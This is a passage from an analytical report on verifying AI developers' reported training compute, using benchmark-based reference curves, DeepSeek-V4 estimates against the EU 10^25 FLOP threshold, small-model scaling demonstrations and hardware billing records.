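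The conclusion depends heavily on the factor of two, for which Amodei gave no measurement. He put the age gap between V3 and the American models it came close to at seven to ten months. Without the factor of two, and with an eight-month halving time instead of his fourfold rate, that gap would explain a saving of only 1.8- to 2.4-fold. V3 would then look between two and five times cheaper than expected, which is well within ordinary dispersion, so his broader point holds even if V3 was somewhat ahead of the trend.

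His fourfold rate also describes cost, so a verifier shouldn't use it to correct a compute estimate. It includes savings from efficiency and hardware, which his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year left out.

Amodei had an obvious interest in making a competitor's achievement look ordinary, and only Anthropic can check his figure for Sonnet. But he could have accused DeepSeek of lying about its costs, and he didn't. He explains why a low cost isn't surprising, but that doesn't confirm the reported cost, because a false figure could easily fit the trend too.

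### The same check on DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released two newer models in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, while V4-Flash has 13 billion and trained on 32 trillion. The formula gives

V4-Pro: 6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × 13 × 10^9 × 32 × 10^12 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro's pre-training is thus 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25. The calculation leaves out post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming, used reinforcement learning on each, and distilled them into one model. If post-training took even half as much compute as Epoch AI's estimate for R1, the total would reach the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines count fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, so V4-Pro is probably above 10^25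 under those rules. A verifier can reach that conclusion from DeepSeek's own figures, without testing the model or suspecting DeepSeek of hiding anything.

Those figures are harder to check against the hardware. The official model card (DeepSeek, 2026) lists the parameters but gives no training compute, GPU-hours or training hardware. Press accounts of the chips differ. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had trained the new model on Huawei's Ascend processors. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reported Huawei's narrower claim that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, and added that DeepSeek hadn't said whether it also used NVIDIA chips. Without the hours and the type of chip, a verifier can't calculate how fast the chips ran or judge whether that speed is plausible.

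A capability check is still possible using DeepSeek's previous base model, V3.2, which is the same size as V3. If V3.2 took about as much compute as V3, then V4-Pro took 3.0 times as much. The rise in MMLU-Pro score from 65.5% for V3.2 to 73.5% for V4-Pro, with the 0.79 slope, also implies about 3.0 times as much compute.

V4-Pro's reported and implied compute agree only if the training recipe hasn't improved since V3. V4 came out 16 months after V3, so a correction with an eight-month halving time would divide the implied compute by four. DeepSeek would then appear to have overstated V4-Pro's compute fourfold, which nobody has reason to suspect. Other benchmarks give very different estimates even before any correction for age.

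| Benchmark | V3.2 | V4-Pro | V4-Pro's implied compute relative to V3.2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, programming | 63.9% | 59.2% | 0.6× |
| MATH | 60.5% | 64.5% | 1.6× |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.5% | 73.5% | 3.0× |
| SimpleQA Verified, factual recall | 28.3% | 55.2% | 28× |

One company built these models and tested them under the same conditions, so differences between developers can't explain the spread. V4-Pro has more than twice as many total parameters as V3.2, which may have improved its factual recall, but the compute formula counts only active parameters.

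CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independently tested the finished V4-Pro model on nine benchmarks, including two that were not public, and combined the results into one capability score. CAISI found that V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. With an eight-month halving time, a typical model of V4-Pro's date would need half of GPT-5's training compute to match it, but OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train GPT-5.

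DeepSeek's own results had put V4-Pro level with models only about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so the disagreement probably comes mostly from the choice of benchmarks. At the rates of capability growth described earlier, the best models' effective compute rises 12- to 26-fold a year, depending on the slope. Six months of progress therefore multiplies effective compute by about 3.5 to 5, and a verifier who relied on DeepSeek's benchmarks would estimate V4-Pro's compute to be higher by that factor than one who used CAISI's.

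## Keeping reference curves current and testing a claim of higher efficiency

The simplest way to repair an old reference curve is to refit it using recent models. Refitting removes the average drift without requiring the halving time, because the new models' scores already reflect their better recipes. It doesn't reduce dispersion, so even a new curve can detect only gaps of about 11-fold or more.

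Because dispersion is so large, a verifier can refit the curve often with very few models. If the models' distances from the curve have a standard deviation of 0.63 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, the height of a curve fitted to n models has a standard error of about

0.63 / √n

With ten models, this is 0.20. Combined with the dispersion, it raises the smallest detectable gap from 11-fold to 12-fold, provided the slope is already known. A verifier can therefore discard models more than six months old and lose little accuracy. The remaining models would be about three months old on average, so with an eight-month halving time, the curve would overestimate compute by a factor of 1.3.

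Capability scores for refitting a reference curve are easy to find, but reliable compute figures are much scarcer. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks used in its general capabilities index, which covers 264 models.

### Compute figures that come from benchmark scores

The developers of leading closed models rarely publish their training compute, so most figures for these models are estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, when a developer doesn't name its chips, researchers may have to guess the type from the institution and the year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but labels the figure speculative. It reasons that Opus 4 almost certainly took more compute than the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and perhaps about as much as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The probable range for Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of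 four.

Some estimates of training compute are based on capability. For an analysis of Chinese models in early 2025, Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It left these estimates out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most. However, its estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra also relies partly on benchmark scores.

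Fitting a new curve to such figures is circular, because the inferred figures lie exactly on the older curve that produced them and pull the new curve back towards it. Suppose the compute needed for a given score has fallen fourfold since the older curve was fitted, and half the models in the refit have inferred compute. The new curve then moves only half as far as it should on a logarithmic scale, so it still overestimates compute by a factor of two.

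Inferred compute figures also make the spread around the curve look smaller than it is. If half of the models had compute inferred from a curve that was still accurate, the standard deviation would appear to fall from 0.63 to 0.45. The verifier would then lower the cutoff from 11-fold to 5.4-fold, and about 12% of honest developers would fail the check instead of the intended 5%.

Using developers' reports avoids this circularity but makes the curve depend on their honesty. If every developer in the reference set reported a third of its true compute, the refitted curve would make a threefold understatement look normal. Better capability scores can't correct this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calculates its scores without assuming a relationship between compute and performance, but a verifier still has to match those scores with someone's compute figures. It therefore makes sense to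 record the method behind each figure, leave out figures inferred from benchmarks, and check how far the curve moves when the self-reported figures are removed.

### Models that could anchor a curve

The best reference models have training compute that outsiders can confirm. Anyone can count a model's parameters if its weights are public, and can check the number of training tokens if its data and logs are public too. DeepSeek's recent models are large enough to be useful references, but outsiders can check only their parameter counts.

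A verifier could also train reference models with a published recipe, such as OLMo-2, which Patel and Han used to represent 2025 in their study of data quality. Renting the chips to train a model with 10^24 FLOP would cost about $700,000 at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler assumed.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports the losses and benchmark results from 130 training experiments that Apple researchers ran on smaller models. The largest model had 17 billion parameters and trained on about 350 billion tokens, which is 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND formula, or about 280 times less than the EU threshold. If the slope were as uncertain as the one Mertens and colleagues estimated, extending a curve from there to the threshold would add an error with a standard deviation of almost a factor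 of four.

Well-documented models are also a biased sample, because companies that publish everything may have less efficient training methods than companies that keep their best ones secret. A curve fitted only to well-documented models would then overestimate a secretive company's compute and make an honest report look too low.

### Training small models with the developer's recipe

A developer that claims an unusually efficient recipe can demonstrate it by training a series of small models while the verifier watches. The verifier fits a curve to the series, extends it to the reported compute, and compares the predicted score with the final model's score. Because all the models share a recipe, the comparison avoids the differences between recipes that cause most of the dispersion, and the main remaining error comes from extrapolation.

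Krajewski and colleagues measured this error for benchmark scores. They trained models with 20 tokens per parameter and fitted

−ln Q = A / F^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more.

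Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score. The error was larger on some mathematics and programming tests, reaching 5.6 points on GSM8K (mathematics) and 13% of the score on LBPP (programming).

A two-point error near a score of 50% changes the implied compute by a factor of about 1.26, using the earlier slope of 0.79. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a verifier could detect gaps of about 1.6-fold while passing 95% of honest developers. That would be enough to catch the twofold violations that Shavit's scheme targets. The slope within one recipe may differ from 0.79, so these figures are uncertain, but this method is clearly more precise than a comparison with other developers' models.

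The main cost is training the largest model in the series. To stay within a 6.7-fold extrapolation for a report of 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have to train a model with about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $1 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. A leading company could afford this, and may already have suitable records, because developers often train small models to plan a large run.

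Longer extrapolations sometimes work. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a programming test, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. However, results on individual problems didn't always improve steadily. A developer's published success is also weak evidence of how often such predictions fail.

### How far a small series can predict

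Researchers don't agree on how far a scaling law can extend beyond its data. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 13 involved training models with more than 2 billion parameters. Most didn't report any meaningful test of the fitted law. Only 28 described the curve-fitting method, and 19 provided analysis code.

Li and colleagues then refitted scaling laws to three collections of training results, changing one decision at a time. The fitted laws depended on which model sizes the team included, how the team chose the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment), and where the fitting program started its search. Replacing an exact count of operations with the 6ND estimate made no visible difference.

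A developer that wants a particular answer could therefore try several reasonable methods and submit the most favourable result. The verifier should choose the model sizes, benchmarks and fitting method before anyone sees the scores.

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) compared several methods of predicting loss at 20 times the compute used for fitting. No combination of training runs and fitting formula was best for both language models and models that also process images. The study gives little direct evidence about frontier models, because its language models had at most a billion parameters and it used a statistical model fitted to 4,524 saved checkpoints instead of new training runs.

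In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) took five published collections of language-model results, left out roughly the tenth of runs with the most compute, and predicted the losses of those runs from the rest. The usual law with separate terms for parameters and data had a typical error of about 2% for two collections, 4% for another, and more than 9% for the remaining two. Bryant and Liu's own formula did better.

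Even small errors in the loss matter because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10%, a 2.2% error in the loss changes the implied compute by a factor of 1.6, and a 9.8% error changes it by a factor of 8.5. The least accurate of these predictions would be less precise than an ordinary capability check with a new curve, which has a standard deviation of about a factor of 4.3.

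Bryant and Liu also stress that a fit holds only for one architecture, data distribution and training recipe. If the developer improved its data halfway through the main run, small models trained on the original data would predict too low a score. The same would happen if some of the recipe's methods, such as techniques that keep large runs stable, helped only large models. Either problem would make an honest developer appear to have understated its compute.

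Another difficulty is that small models can barely do hard tests. Krajewski and colleagues excluded results less than five percentage points above random guessing as too noisy. A verifier therefore has to use easier benchmarks for the small models, even if a score on advanced mathematics raised the doubt about the report. If the recipe includes a teacher model, the small models will benefit from it too, so the series can test only the student's training compute.

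### Secrecy and false demonstrations

A developer may refuse to demonstrate a recipe because it is a trade secret. Heim and Koessler raise this objection to regulating effective compute, the quantity such a test would measure. They warn that publishing effective compute figures could reveal a company's algorithmic progress and intensify competition. Partly for this reason, and partly because there is no standard way to measure effective compute, they recommended in 2024 that regulators not use it. They thought it was better suited to companies' internal safety decisions.

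Inspectors could watch the runs on the developer's own machines and take away only the scores. They could also use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the chip's owner can't read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the current versions on AI chips suit small tasks on a single chip rather than training across a cluster. One H100 performing 400 trillion operations per second would take about a month to reach 10^21 FLOP, so predicting a model at the EU threshold would mean extrapolating 10,000-fold.

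A dishonest developer could also demonstrate a better recipe than the one it used for the main run, such as one it developed later. Results from the small models would then predict a high score at the reported compute, so the final model's score would not reveal the unreported operations. The verifier could compare the demonstrated architecture with the final model's and ask for checkpoints saved during the original run. A change in the training data is harder to detect.

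### Setting a minimum from the best known recipe

If the developer won't demonstrate its recipe, a verifier can still compare the reported compute with the lowest amount known to have produced the same capability. However, developers with ordinary recipes could still understate their compute down to that amount.

Adding reference models weakens this test, even if every figure in the dataset is correct, because the most efficient model in a larger set tends to need less compute. With a standard deviation of 0.63, the most efficient of ten models typically needs about 9 times less compute than the average model, and the most efficient of 100 needs about 38 times less. A developer with an average recipe could divide its true compute by the corresponding factor and still report more than the minimum.

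Reported compute below the minimum should prompt questions, but it doesn't prove that the developer lied. Even if recipes had stopped improving, a new model would have a 1 in 101 chance of being more efficient than all of 100 earlier models, and better recipes raise that chance.

The verifier can first ask whether the report leaves out compute used to generate data or train a teacher model. New tests in unrelated fields can then show whether the high score reflects general capability or training for a particular benchmark. If the model still seems more capable than its reported compute would predict, the verifier has good reason to ask for a series of small models or access to training records.

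The number of cases should be manageable. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A check that wrongly flags 5% of honest developers would lead to one or two unnecessary inquiries among 30 models and about ten among 200. That error rate is acceptable if flagged developers only have to answer a list of questions, but not if they are fined.

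### Using hardware records to determine the amount

Hardware records can put an upper bound on how much compute a developer used, without any assumption about the developer's training recipe. Cloud companies already record chip types and chip-hours for billing. Ansari rates these records, physical inspections and basic power monitoring as usable now.

If a cloud company had confirmed the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3, a verifier could have calculated the maximum training compute. At the H800's peak 8-bit speed, those hours allow about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Training seldom runs much above half of peak speed, so a realistic maximum is 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the 6ND figure. A billing record would therefore have left much less room for understatement than a comparison of benchmark scores.

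Training logs can narrow the range further. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggests having data centres log what their chips do and having verifiers re-run some of the work on hardware both sides trust. If a tenth of the logged segments were false, re-running 20 segments chosen at random would have an 88% chance of including at least one false segment. The check works only if re-running a false segment reliably exposes it.

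Other methods need more development. Ansari cites a classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on workloads designed to deceive it. H100 chips can already count their own operations, but NVIDIA designed those counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

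Even accurate records can be incomplete. A company may own undeclared chips, or it may divide a training run among several cloud providers, in which case no single provider's records would show the whole run. BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Ansari notes that its developers could in theory have disguised this as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP.

A capability check can help here because a model's score reflects all its training, including work on undeclared chips. If a model is far more capable than expected from its declared compute, inspectors have a reason to look for missing records. Inspectors could sensibly use scores to choose which developers to inspect, then use records to determine how much compute those developers used.

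### Whether regular updates are enough

Heim and Koessler expect efficiency gains to gradually weaken the relationship between compute and capability. They suggest that regulators consider whether to update a threshold at least every couple of months. They think the threshold should fall no faster than efficiency improves, because society may also get better at managing capable models.

The size of an update depends heavily on its purpose. If the EU had lowered its threshold to match an eight-month halving time since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, the threshold would have reached about 10^24 FLOP by October 2026. The rules would then apply to many smaller developers, which is one reason Heim and Koessler give for possibly raising a threshold instead. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The choice between these two thresholds, which differ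 a hundredfold, depends on whether regulators want to cover a fixed level of capability or only the leading companies, and better measurement can't settle that.

Heim and Koessler's case is strongest on verification, because a cloud provider's measurement of a customer's compute stays valid however efficient the training method becomes. Their expectation of gradual change is less secure. They wrote in 2024, before reasoning models became common, and individual models can differ widely even if the average changes gradually.

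In their joint article, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind authors argue that regularly updating the reference curves would be enough only if pre-training algorithms were all that changed. Developers now also use distillation, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and reward models, which score a model's answers during training. These methods add different amounts of capability per FLOP, and researchers know little about how they interact.

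One curve can't cover models with very different amounts of reinforcement learning. For example, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. With the 0.79 slope, that gain would imply an 8,000-fold increase in compute, though this figure isn't a real measure of efficiency because the slope comes from a different kind of test.

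A verifier could partly solve this by keeping separate curves for base models and finished models, if developers provide access to both. The article also gives good reasons to keep using compute. Auditors can check it after training and compare it across companies, and according to the article, the most capable models will probably remain among those trained with the most compute. Compute can therefore still help regulators choose which models to examine, even if it predicts their capability poorly.

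Ansari calls efficiency a structural threat to compute-based rules. He expects these rules to need continual adjustment and, eventually, support from tests of capability or outputs. He also points out that the EU's rules and the former US rules relied on self-reported compute, with no independent technical check.

Efficiency gains make some training runs harder to find, because a developer needs fewer chips to reach the same capability and can spread them over several sites. They don't make a hardware count less accurate. Ansari cites companies that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier, but it will become easier to train models with a given level of dangerous capability this way.

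His proposal to add capability tests makes sense for a regulator worried about dangerous models, who can test for the danger directly. It is much less useful to an inspector who must decide whether a developer exceeded a legal compute limit, because converting a test score into FLOP requires the same unreliable reference curve.
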